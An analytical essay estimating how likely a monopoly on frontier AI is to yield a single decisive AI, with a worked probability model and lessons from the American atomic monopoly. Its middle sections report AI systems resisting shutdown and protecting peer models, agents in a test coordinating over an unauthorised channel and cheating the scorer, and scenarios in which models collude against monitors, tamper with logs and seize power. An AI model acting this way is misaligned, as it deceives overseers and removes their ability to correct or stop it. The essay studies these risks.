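# Monopoly on advanced AI development and the chance of a single decisive AI

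## What a monopoly on AI development and a single-AI outcome are

A monopoly on AI development exists when only one developer, or only developers under one government's control, can build the most capable AI systems. A single-AI outcome is a future in which one AI system has decisive power over the world. Writers usually discuss the two together because a developer without rivals could end up with a system that nobody else can restrain. The dispute over how likely this is goes back at least to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about it on the blog they then shared. Most of the terms now used in the dispute come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

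### Sole ability to build

A developer, or project, is a company, government programme or consortium that builds AI systems under one chain of command. OpenAI is a developer, and a government laboratory modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb, would be one too. The frontier consists of the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, released or not. If a company sells a model that solves 60% of the problems on a hard test while its staff use one that solves 80%, the staff's model is the one at the frontier.

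A monopoly here means that only one organization can build frontier AI, whatever its share of sales. A company with 90% of the world's AI subscribers has no monopoly if three rivals can train equally good models, while a secret military laboratory might have one even with no customers.

A company that alone can build frontier AI is still subject to a state, which can tax it, split it up or seize its data centres. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with stealing the world's resources. He wrote this in the discussion below *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary of chapter 5 of Bostrom's book for an online reading group. A government that holds the monopoly has no such authority above it. Its monopoly can also coexist with competition at home. For example, five laboratories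 in one country might compete for customers and staff. If the government can order any of them to stop or to hand over a model, and no laboratory abroad can match them, the government holds the monopoly.

Sole control of an input to AI development is different from a monopoly on the development itself. The input that matters most in this debate is compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. Analysts often count it in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, so a data centre with 50,000 chips, each twice as fast as an H100, holds 100,000 H100 equivalents. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the lithography machines that factories use to print the most advanced chips, but it doesn't build frontier AI. Whoever controls such an input may be able to shut others out, but still needs researchers, data and a working method to build the finished system. Conversely, chips may be on sale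 to everyone while only one developer knows how to use them to build the best model.

### One developer, one AI, one ruler

People often confuse three situations: having only one developer that can build frontier AI, only one AI system, or only one ruler of the world. Any of them can occur without the others.

A company with a monopoly on AI development might sell its AI to a wide range of organisations, each of which gets a version modified for its own goals. Grace writes that this AI has in some sense taken over the world, but that the resulting agents act on behalf of much of society. Together, the copies might outperform all of humanity and still have no strategic advantage, because they do not act as a unit. Grace adds that different parties usually end up controlling a new technology in this way.

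Whether AI systems count as one AI depends on their goals. Ten million copies with the same goals are one AI, but two models from the same company are separate AIs if their goals conflict. A single AI can exist without a monopoly on AI development and without a world ruler. For example, suppose ten developers can build frontier AI, but nine switch theirs off because the tenth developer's system is cheaper to run. Copies of that system, all with the same goals, then do the office work of every country, but each government can still shut down the copies on its own soil.

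A single governing authority could rule the world without a monopoly on AI. For example, a democratic world republic could license a dozen developers and allow a thousand different AI systems to run.

In a single-AI outcome, there is one AI and one ruler. The alternative is a multipolar outcome, in which several AI systems or their owners hold power and none can overrule the rest. For example, two states might each run their armed forces with AI, with neither able to disarm the other. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) makes the same distinction in religious terms and says that the balance among many AIs might last a long time without being permanent. It also says that, until recently, most discussion of AI assumed there would be a single AI.

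*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion partly by who would control the winning AI. Under the paper's "dominance doctrine", the first actor to build an AI beyond human ability keeps it under control and gains overwhelming power over everyone else. Holders of the "extinction doctrine" expect AI to advance about as fast and become about as powerful, but think humans will lose control of it. A single decisive AI could come about under either doctrine, with a government or company ruling through it under the first and the AI itself in charge under the second.

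### Bostrom's question

Bostrom asks in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* whether one AI project will get so far ahead of the others that it can "dictate the future". Grace's summary divides this into whether a project will gain a decisive strategic advantage and whether it will use that advantage to form a singleton.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on the same chapter, gives the example of a state that could disarm every other country at the click of a switch, with no deaths or damage. The later *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a narrower test, under which the actor must be able to stop all others from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and must plausibly have the political will to do so.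 By that test, a bioweapon that kills nearly everyone might be decisive for a terrorist group but worthless to a democracy. Bostrom separates the advantage from the willingness to use it. There is good reason to follow him, because the narrower test rules out by definition an actor that has the advantage but lacks the will to use it. The United States may have been such an actor from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only nuclear power. It debated a preventive war and a world authority over atomic weapons but did not establish a world government, though it is hard to tell whether the bombs of those years were enough for world domination.

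Bostrom defined the term singleton before the book, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), a short paper that a journal printed in 2006. A singleton is a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. An AI could fill this role, as could a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that all sufficiently powerful agents follow and enforce on one another. Every single-AI outcome is therefore a singleton, but many possible singletons have no AI at the top. A singleton may be good, bad or neutral, and it may contain many different people and groups with their own goals, as a liberal state does. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as how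 to avoid an arms race. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, and he named a decisive lead in AI as one route. This opinion is sometimes mistaken for a forecast about AI, but it covers singletons of every kind.

Three more terms are needed to explain why Bostrom thinks one project might pull so far ahead. The lead (or lag) is the time a follower needs to reach the level the leader has now. If the leader reaches some level in January and the follower reaches it in July, the lead is six months. The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress in which AI does the research that improves AI. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. Suppose AI systems doing research need twelve months to double the speed of their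 own work, then six months for the next doubling, then three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, infinitely many would fit into 24 months. In practice, shortages of chips, power or experimental results would slow the process at some point, but how soon is disputed.

The faster the takeoff, the larger the capability gap that a given lead produces. A developer six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as its follower if capability doubles every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. In a fast takeoff, a project that starts soon after the leader might therefore still be far less capable when the leader finishes.

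Writers use "fast" and "slow" takeoff to mean different lengths of time. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* uses "slow takeoff" for one that lasts months to years. Two people who both expect a takeoff to last eighteen months may therefore seem to disagree, because one calls it moderate and the other calls it slow.

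### Those who expect several winners

In 2008, Yudkowsky believed that an AI would at some point become able to improve itself strongly and repeatedly, and would then become vastly more capable (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). He thought a small group of programmers could bring this about because he believed that intelligence depends mostly on architecture, and that architecture depends on a few deep insights.

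Hanson and Christiano expect progress to be spread across many parties instead. In a 2014 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson found it plausible that machines would come to do nearly all mental tasks better than people, but doubted there would be a "local explosion", in which one project with a tiny share of the world's resources goes within weeks from weaker than a single human to strong enough to take over. Hanson argued that a broadly capable system needs thousands of good parts, and that the rest of the world is already improving such parts as fast as it can. Hanson compared expecting a local explosion to hearing in the year 1000 that "industry" was coming and imagining a blacksmith forging one at home. In a guest contribution to Grace's summary, Christiano reasons that new technologies have usually spread, and concludes that a small team would need something like a 10,000-fold jump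 in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Christiano expects less sharing in wartime, with perhaps a handful of rival factions left at the end.

AI can spread through some channels that industry lacked. One is open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download and run. A university with enough chips can keep using its copy even if the developer later regrets the release. Another is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A follower might ask the leader's model a million questions and train its own model on the answers. Neither channel helps much if the developer keeps its model secret.

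The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Hanson took Yudkowsky to mean growth by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky replied that his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. Hanson then pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unheard of. By then they were arguing about secrecy and how rivals would react, which are easier questions to make progress on than the nature of intelligence. Christiano also agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise.

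Some details of both sides' views now look wrong. Hanson's 2014 guess that software might rival human abilities "in centuries" seems too slow, and today's systems came from costly training on large amounts of data and compute, not from a few programmers with a deep insight. That kind of AI suggests a takeoff of months or years, during which several projects might advance together. But gradual progress does not guarantee many winners. In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo grants continuous growth for the sake of argument and argues that a single winner is still possible.

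### The questions to answer

An estimate of how likely a single decisive AI is depends on the answers to these questions, best taken in this order:

1. By what steps would one developer's position turn into one AI's decisive power, and how likely is each step given the one before it?
2. How long did the holders of past technological monopolies keep them, and what did they gain?
3. How concentrated is AI development today, and does the market tend towards one company?
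4. How far ahead is the leading developer, and by what means do rivals catch up?
5. Does a lead grow once AI does the research? Yudkowsky's case depends on this far more than Hanson's does.
6. How large a lead would be decisive, and what would rivals do before anyone had it?
7. How could a government bring AI development under its sole control, or keep another government from doing so?
8. What would change if one project built frontier AI instead of several?

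## The steps from one developer to one decisive AI

The argument that a monopoly leads to a single decisive AI has three steps. First, one developer or government holds a monopoly at the critical time. Second, that monopolist gains a decisive strategic advantage. Third, one AI ends up with that advantage, rather than several AIs or the people who run the project. A single decisive AI could also emerge without a monopoly if one of several developers got far enough ahead of the rest, so an estimate of its probability has to include that possibility.

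### What a monopoly adds at each link

The critical time is the period when a lead in AI can turn into power over everyone else. It probably falls around the point where AI takes over AI research, because a lead of a few months may then mean a much larger gap in ability. A monopoly of only six months might matter a great deal if it falls within this period, while one that ends two years earlier hardly matters. A lead may also create the monopoly during this period. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, sees a good chance that a company a few months ahead when AI takes over AI research would quickly build AI vastly more powerful than any competitor's.

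A monopoly makes a decisive lead more likely mainly because nobody else has an AI of similar strength for defence. Software developers already rely on AI to find and patch the flaws that AI can discover, and Cotra expects auditors, police forces and armies to come to depend on AI in the same way. A government could use one company's AI to guard against another's if there were several strong developers, but with only one, it would have to rely on that company's AI for protection from the same AI.

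Pooling resources adds to the lead. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI eventually takes over. In the story, officials draw up a plan to give OpenBrain the data centres of its American competitors, which would raise its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%, compared with 10% for the leading Chinese project.

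A monopolist is also under less pressure to sell its best system. The AI Futures Project's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes the opposite situation, in which three American companies are within a month of one another. They need customers and investors, so they release powerful agents early. One agent removes a safety check from hospital software, four patients die, and Congress gives the Department of Energy access to frontier models for testing. The commentary on the scenario concludes that outside use probably lowers the risk of concentrated power, because society finds out what the AI can do. A developer that kept its best AI to itself would give no such warning. Cotra thinks it might use the AI to develop weapons that threaten the American military.

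Paul Christiano expects the developer to sell anyway, because a technology becomes more useful the more widely its owner deploys it. Grace thinks the choice between selling and hoarding will probably be obvious in the circumstances. For example, a lone inventor of writing would have been foolish to keep it secret in order to seek power. A developer with a monopoly doesn't risk losing customers to a rival, but it can still profit from selling.

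At the last step, a monopoly leaves fewer outsiders able to notice that training gave the AI goals its makers did not intend, or that someone secretly trained it to serve, say, the chief executive instead of the law. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses its own older models to monitor the newest one, and the strongest monitor colludes with its successor. In the scenario with three companies, the government has two rival companies' models test each other. The misaligned model tampers with its logs, which makes the results ambiguous, but officials still find it more likely than not to be misaligned and order it shut down. Less outside scrutiny raises both the risk that an AI with unintended goals takes power and the risk that an executive does so through a secretly loyal AI, and it is hard to say which it raises more.

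### A worked estimate

The following figures are illustrative and do not come from any forecast. Suppose the chance of a monopoly at the critical time is 0.3. The chance that some developer gains a decisive lead is 0.5 with a monopoly and 0.1 without one. If a developer does gain such a lead, the chance that it ends with one AI is 0.4 in both cases. The calculation is then:

- with a monopoly: 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.060
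- without a monopoly: 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.028
- total: 0.088

About two thirds of the risk comes through a monopoly. If governments cut the chance of a monopoly to 0.1, the risk through a monopoly becomes 0.020 and the risk without one becomes 0.036, so the total falls to 0.056. Even if they ruled out a monopoly, the total would still be 0.04.

Which input matters most depends on how one varies the inputs. The table changes one at a time and keeps the others at their original values.

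| Input | Illustrative value | Total if halved | Total if 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a monopoly | 0.3 | 0.064 | 0.104 |
| Decisive lead, with a monopoly | 0.5 | 0.058 | 0.100 |
| Decisive lead, without a monopoly | 0.1 | 0.074 | 0.116 |
| Lead ends with one AI | 0.4 | 0.044 | 0.110 |

Halving the chance that the lead ends with one AI changes the total more than halving any other input, because that chance multiplies both routes. Adding ten percentage points has the largest effect when applied to the chance of a decisive lead without a monopoly, because it doubles a small number that applies in 70% of cases. It is more useful to vary each input over the range one finds believable. If someone could accept anything from 0.1 to 0.8 for the chance that the lead ends with one AI, that uncertainty alone moves the total between 0.022 and 0.176. More research on the chance of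 a monopoly would not help them much.

The definition of a monopoly also affects how much of the risk falls under each of the two routes. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese project DeepCent is two to three months behind OpenBrain in the autumn of 2027, when AI already does most of the research. If DeepCent counts as able to build frontier AI, OpenBrain has no monopoly, and a reader who finds the story plausible should raise the 0.1. If not, that reader should raise the 0.3 instead. Either definition works, but the estimator has to choose one before filling in the numbers.

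### Whether one developer means one AI

The 0.4 depends heavily on whether the monopolist's many copies act together. Grace's point that a very capable AI may not be a single strategic unit applies most strongly to a company that leases its AI to thousands of customers. The same problem arises in law, because a court cannot deter an AI without knowing where one AI ends and another begins. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose drawing the boundary around shared, coherent goals, regardless of model or company.

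They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart, so Anna always gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not change Betty's behaviour, and the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both. Copies of the same model could resemble the twins in either case.

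Whether copies of an AI would combine depends largely on whether each copy's goals refer to itself. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. Arbel and colleagues suggest that an AI trained to be helpful may similarly want to be the one that helps its user, not just want the user to get help. A million copies with goals like that, working for competing firms, would have little reason to combine.

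Arbel and colleagues cite some evidence that certain AI models extend their self-interest to copies of themselves. In tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told in the prompt that the computer held their only copy. This increase was fairly small, though, and the models may have been reacting to the prompt's dramatic wording.

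In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days of work at OpenAI by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, communicated through a channel that nobody had authorised. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then worked together for days on ways to make the scoring system accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Agents from one developer can thus start working together very quickly once they can communicate,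 but some may not join. These agents were also all trying to pass the same test, whereas copies working for different customers would have different tasks.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) offers a formal way to decide whether a group of agents counts as one agent. It addresses the risk that simple agents might inadvertently form a collective agent with goals and abilities that none of them has individually. The method starts with a detailed causal model of how the agents influence one another, then checks whether a simpler model that treats the group as one agent faithfully captures the same behaviour. The result can be a matter of degree. When applied to voting systems, for example, the method measures how far the voters act as one agent. Nobody has yet applied it to a frontier developer's whole population of AI agents.

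Someone estimating the chance of a single decisive AI can look at how a model's copies communicate and who sets their goals. The 400,000 copies of OpenBrain's strongest model in *AI 2027* share a memory and act almost as a single mind. In the scenario with three companies, OpenBrain locks its model's shared memory to stop hidden communication. A monopolist is closer to having one AI if it runs most of its copies itself, on its own research and with a shared memory, than if its customers retrain their copies and keep them apart.

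We can include this in the estimate by splitting the 0.4 according to whether the copies of the developer's AI act as a unit. If the chance of ending with one AI is 0.6 when they do and 0.1 when they don't, and the chance that they do is 0.6, the result is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4, as before. If the chance that they act as a unit is only 0.2, the result would be 0.2, and the total would fall by half, to 0.044.

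### Several developers and one bloc

Having several developers offers protection only if their AIs restrain one another. Cotra points out that the American and Chinese militaries may both come to depend on AI and will probably train their systems in broadly similar ways. If both systems were severely misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments. They could do this even with different goals, as long as humans stood in the way of both.

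The "race" ending of *AI 2027* describes how two rival AIs might be replaced by one. OpenBrain's Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI reach a secret agreement. Each tells its own country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons, and a huge arms build-up follows. The two governments then make peace and agree to replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It officially serves both countries, but its real goals are a compromise between those of the two AIs, and it has no rival. The replacement happens in stages, which makes it dangerous for either AI to break the agreement. If one did so when the changeover was 30% complete, it would have to fight the part of its own infrastructure that already ran the successor.

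This counts as a single-AI outcome because one system has replaced two. If two AIs removed humans from power and then kept separate forces and goals, the outcome would still be multipolar, even though most people would notice little difference.

In the story, Agent-5 is far beyond the best human experts by 2028, while the Chinese AI is only mildly superhuman, so it is unclear why Agent-5 should share anything. The weaker AI might also do better by warning its own government. In the scenario with three companies, the AIs bargain on more even terms. OpenBrain's misaligned model, expecting a shutdown, lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and joins forces with China's leading AI. Neither can seize power alone, so each has a reason to keep cooperating. They later make a deal with a third AI, which is American and well-behaved, and all three design an enforcer that will run on most of the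 world's AI chips. Making enough of the special chips takes most of a year, and for the first few months governments have to switch off about 90% of the world's AI compute to enforce the deal.

The similar endings are weak evidence that AIs would merge this way. The later scenario took Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, and its writer was unsure whether the reappearance reflected something about reality or just a lack of imagination. Kokotajlo commented that the later scenario's events were a bit too fast and too optimistic, but that he had often seen similar things happen in exercises where people play out such crises.

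Experiments so far concern a simpler kind of cooperation. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, tested eight models from American and Chinese developers. The researchers told each model about its past interactions with another model and gave it no instruction to protect that model. All eight still protected the other model at least some of the time, for example by making deliberate errors, disabling the shutdown process or copying its parameters elsewhere. The rate reached 99% in some conditions and was higher when the other model had been cooperative. Protecting another AI from shutdown is much easier than negotiating a division of power with it, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. Still, the results count against assuming that one AI will reliably report another.

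Cooperation between AIs could change the value of preventing a monopoly. In the worked example, the chance of several developers and no decisive lead is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. If their AIs then have a 5% chance of merging and taking over, the total risk rises by about 0.03 to 0.12. If that chance were above roughly 18%, making a monopoly less likely would increase the total risk of a single-AI outcome, because separate AIs would have more opportunities to merge. Few of the arguments for having several developers include an estimate of this chance, although their conclusion depends on it.

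### Time to be careful

A monopolist can delay a model that seems dangerous without losing its lead to a rival. Cotra notes that a tighter race leaves less slack for work on keeping control of an AI and on alignment, which means giving it the goals its makers intend. The outcome of *AI 2027* depends on a decision about whether to delay. OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that the company's model is working against the company and asks to suspend the model's use. With its rival DeepCent two months behind, the oversight committee votes 6–4 to continue. If DeepCent had been two years behind, the committee would have lacked the strongest argument for continuing.

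But a comfortable lead does not necessarily make a developer careful. Later in the same story, DeepCent is three months behind and China offers large concessions for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop when they are winning. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* also notes that more developers improve the chance that at least one of them succeeds at alignment.

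If a monopolist's greater care reduces the chance that a decisive lead ends with one AI from 0.4 to 0.2, and the chance without a monopoly stays at 0.4, the overall chance of a single decisive AI falls from 0.088 to 0.058. That outcome is still more likely with a monopoly (0.10) than without one (0.04). The monopolist's chance of a decisive lead ending with one AI would have to fall below 0.08 for a monopoly to be safer. Unless the extra care also prevents the decisive lead, much of the probability it removes shifts to outcomes in which human rulers hold the advantage.

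### Links that depend on one another

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps as if they were independent gives the wrong total. In the worked example, the overall chance of a decisive lead is 0.22, counting cases with and without a monopoly. Multiplying 0.3 by 0.22 by 0.4 gives 0.026, less than a third of the correct total, because it leaves out both the route without a monopoly and the fact that a monopoly makes the lead more likely.

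A shared cause can produce the same error in a way that is harder to notice. For example, the speed of the takeoff may affect every link. Suppose a fast and a slow takeoff are equally likely. In the fast case, the chance of a monopoly is 0.5, the chance of a decisive lead given the monopoly is 0.8, and the chance of the lead ending with one AI is 0.6. In the slow case, these chances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The averages across the two cases are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, as in the worked example, and multiplying them gives 0.06. But multiplying the chances within each case gives 0.24 for the fast takeoff and 0.004 for the slow one, which average 0.122, about twice as much. The simplest way to avoid the error is to make a separate estimate for each takeoff speed and then average the results.

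### When human rule becomes AI rule

Another common mistake is to count a human dictatorship as a single-AI outcome. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes misuse, where people use AI to do harm and the AI may work exactly as designed, from misalignment, where the AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. A president who uses an obedient AI to take permanent control of a country is a case of misuse. Suppose that, in the worked example, a decisive lead ends with one AI in 40% of cases, with human rulers in 45% and with several AIs in 15%. Adding the human rulers would raise the total from 0.088 to 0.187. That is a reasonable estimate of the chance that either human rulers or a single AI would control the world, but it overstates the chance that a single AI would. The two outcomes also need different remedies, since better alignment would not stop the president and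 might make the AI more reliable at helping him or her.

A human dictatorship becomes a single-AI outcome when the rulers can no longer overrule, replace or switch off the AI and remain in power. This may happen gradually. A ruler who no longer trusts soldiers and officials replaces them with AI, which removes the people who could have restrained it. In the *AI 2027* scenario, Agent-5 avoids an open coup in late 2027 because humans could probably still shut it down. By the middle of 2028 it still needs permission for major decisions, but the authorities almost always agree to its proposals and the monitoring system no longer works. The AI has taken power somewhere between those dates, although the same people are in office. An observer should therefore check whether the rulers have recently rejected the AI's advice on something important and got their way, and whether they still have people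 and equipment outside its control to enforce the decision.

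## How long past technological monopolies lasted and what they gave their holders

The worked example assumed, for illustration, that a developer with a monopoly gains a decisive lead half the time. One way to check that figure is to look at past technological monopolies. Several states have each been the only one with a powerful technology, and none came to rule the world. Their leads over the next competitor lasted from a few weeks to more than thirty years. Some conquered large territories, usually with help from factors other than technology.

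### Choosing cases before looking at results

A base rate is the share of similar past cases in which an event happened. To find one for technological monopolies, an estimator should first write down a rule for which cases count, such as "every weapon since 1900 that one state had while at least one rival was trying to build it", then list every case that fits before looking up how each turned out. Someone who works from memory will think of Cortés long before thinking of a lead that came to nothing. Suppose a hundred states have held a technological lead and five of them used it to dominate their rivals. If a list made from memory includes all five but only ten of the others, it suggests a rate of 33% when the true rate is 5%.

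For each case, the estimator records how long the lead lasted, how it ended and whether the holder used it to dominate others. Each of these requires judgment. A lead in weapons can be measured from the holder's first test to a rival's first test, or from the holder's first usable arsenal to the rival's. For a monopoly that still holds, such as ASML's on the most advanced lithography machines, the estimator knows only a minimum length, and leaving such cases out makes monopolies look shorter than they are. It also helps to record separately whether the holder could have dominated others and whether it tried.

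The rate of success also depends on the size of the area considered. Nobody has ever ruled the world, so the historical rate of world domination is zero. Regional conquests give a more varied record, but they are less like the situation people worry about with AI.

### The American bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and was the only country to have one for the next four years. All five major powers had worked on the bomb during the war, so Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) treats its development as something of a natural experiment. The American programme spent about $15 million in its first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three. Only 8% of the cost was for scientific work, while about 60% was for separating the rare kind of uranium that a bomb needs from the common kind.

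The Americans wrongly thought they were in a close race with Germany to build the atomic bomb. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Hitler decided against an all-out effort in June 1942, after advisers told him that a bomb would take three to four years. *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023), an essay prompted by Richard Rhodes's history of the Manhattan Project, describes how Hiroshima led Stalin to expand the Soviet effort enormously. According to the essay, without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have come several years later, and several countries would probably have built it at about the same time. On that view, the United States had a monopoly because it made an all-out effort while other countries had more urgent uses for their factories.

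The United States had very few bombs for most of this period. The table shows the Department of Energy's official figures, from *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, beside higher figures from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, part of a standard collection of American historical statistics.

| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Total yield in megatons | Bombs (Gartner) |
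|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

The official series is better to use because the government released it from its own records. Both series show a tiny arsenal until 1948 and rapid growth afterward. Tests in the spring of 1948 confirmed a new design that got 75% more explosive power from the same amount of material, and mass production of bombs began in March 1949.

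The United States had only 50 atomic bombs in mid-1948, and its air force could have used even fewer at short notice. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that none of the bombs was assembled. It took 39 men more than two days to put one together, and only about thirty bombers could carry atomic bombs.

### Secrecy and spies

The American government tried to protect its lead in atomic weapons by controlling knowledge and materials. In 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard had begun urging colleagues not to publish their research, and the authorities later stopped the publication of important atomic research. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, put the main laboratory in the desert at Los Alamos. The United States and Britain also bought up uranium, and by the end of the war they controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore.

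Soviet spies got past much of the secrecy around the atomic bomb. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed on a summary of Britain's research at about the time American scientists were learning of it. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who worked at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946, supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. So did Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, and having two independent sources reassured Soviet scientists that the design was not a trap. By one Soviet estimate, spies delivered about 10,000 typed pages. Most of the spies acted out of political conviction, and some were offended by offers of money.

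Efforts to keep the bomb secret also revealed information. Soviet physicists guessed in 1940 that the Americans were working on a bomb because well-known names had stopped appearing in scientific journals. In August 1945 Groves released the Smyth Report, a public account of the project, hoping to make clear what people could and could not discuss. The first printing contained a sentence about a problem that can shut down a reactor, and the second left it out. Soviet readers compared the two line by line and learned from the omission that the problem was important. Ord counts the mere fact that a bomb could work among the most important secrets, and the United States revealed it by bombing Hiroshima.

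Ord estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years, so the American monopoly would otherwise have lasted five or six. The historian David Holloway thinks the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any American intelligence. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that spying saved much time, since Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything they received. Holloway's view seems more likely, because checking a design is normally quicker than inventing one. But even complete drawings did not give the Soviet Union reactors, plutonium or a trained workforce. The Soviet Union also took uranium from defeated Germany, which Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet programme, believed brought forward its first plutonium reactor by about a year.

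### The Baruch Plan

The United States offered conditionally to give up its nuclear monopoly. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself, so that governments would not have to rely on one another's promises. Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's representative, took a version of this plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added punishments for states that broke the rules, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

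Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which governments would ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones before discussing inspection and enforcement. Baruch's order would have required the Soviet Union to stop its own programme and admit inspectors while the Americans still had bombs, whereas the Americans would have had to disarm under Gromyko's with no way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American approach in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council, and the talks produced no agreement.

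Scholars explain the plan's failure in different ways. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Among them, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe blame early Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues put more weight on the Soviet belief that the plan would make American dominance permanent. They contrast the plan with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further.

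A fairer offer might have failed too. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had set up a committee to run a crash programme, and he had little reason to trust a body in which the United States could count on most of the votes. The exposure of a Soviet spy ring in Canada in early 1946 had also made American politicians less willing to share anything. Whatever the main cause, the United States could not use its lead to secure an agreement that the second-strongest state would accept. Such an agreement would have been a step towards a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

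### Calls for war or world government

Some people wanted the United States to use the bomb, or threaten to, while no other country had it. The best known was the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who published an essay on the bomb and civilisation within two weeks of Hiroshima. He wanted a world authority with a monopoly on serious weapons, and in the following years he argued that the West should press the Soviet Union to join one and be ready to go to war if it refused. In late 1948 he described three possible futures: a war before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, a far bloodier war afterwards, or submission. He later became a leading campaigner for nuclear disarmament and for a time denied having held these views, but admitted to them in a 1959 television interview.

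Winston Churchill, then in opposition, said in October 1948 that the West should press its demands before the Soviet Union got the bomb. He thought this was the most likely way to reach a settlement without bloodshed. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured a preventive war. Albert Einstein wanted a world government, but hoped to achieve it by consent.

The American government did not take this advice. In April 1950 its main strategy review, NSC-68, rejected preventive war partly because many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. It also judged that an atomic attack alone would not make the Soviet leaders surrender, and that they could still take most of Europe and Asia.

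### Why four years of sole possession did not bring domination

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. An American aircraft picked up radioactive dust a few days later, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. The Central Intelligence Agency had thought mid-1953 the most likely date. American leaders had earlier overestimated Germany's progress toward a bomb, and this time they had underestimated the Soviet Union's. A developer's estimate of its own lead in AI may be just as unreliable, especially when rivals work in secret.

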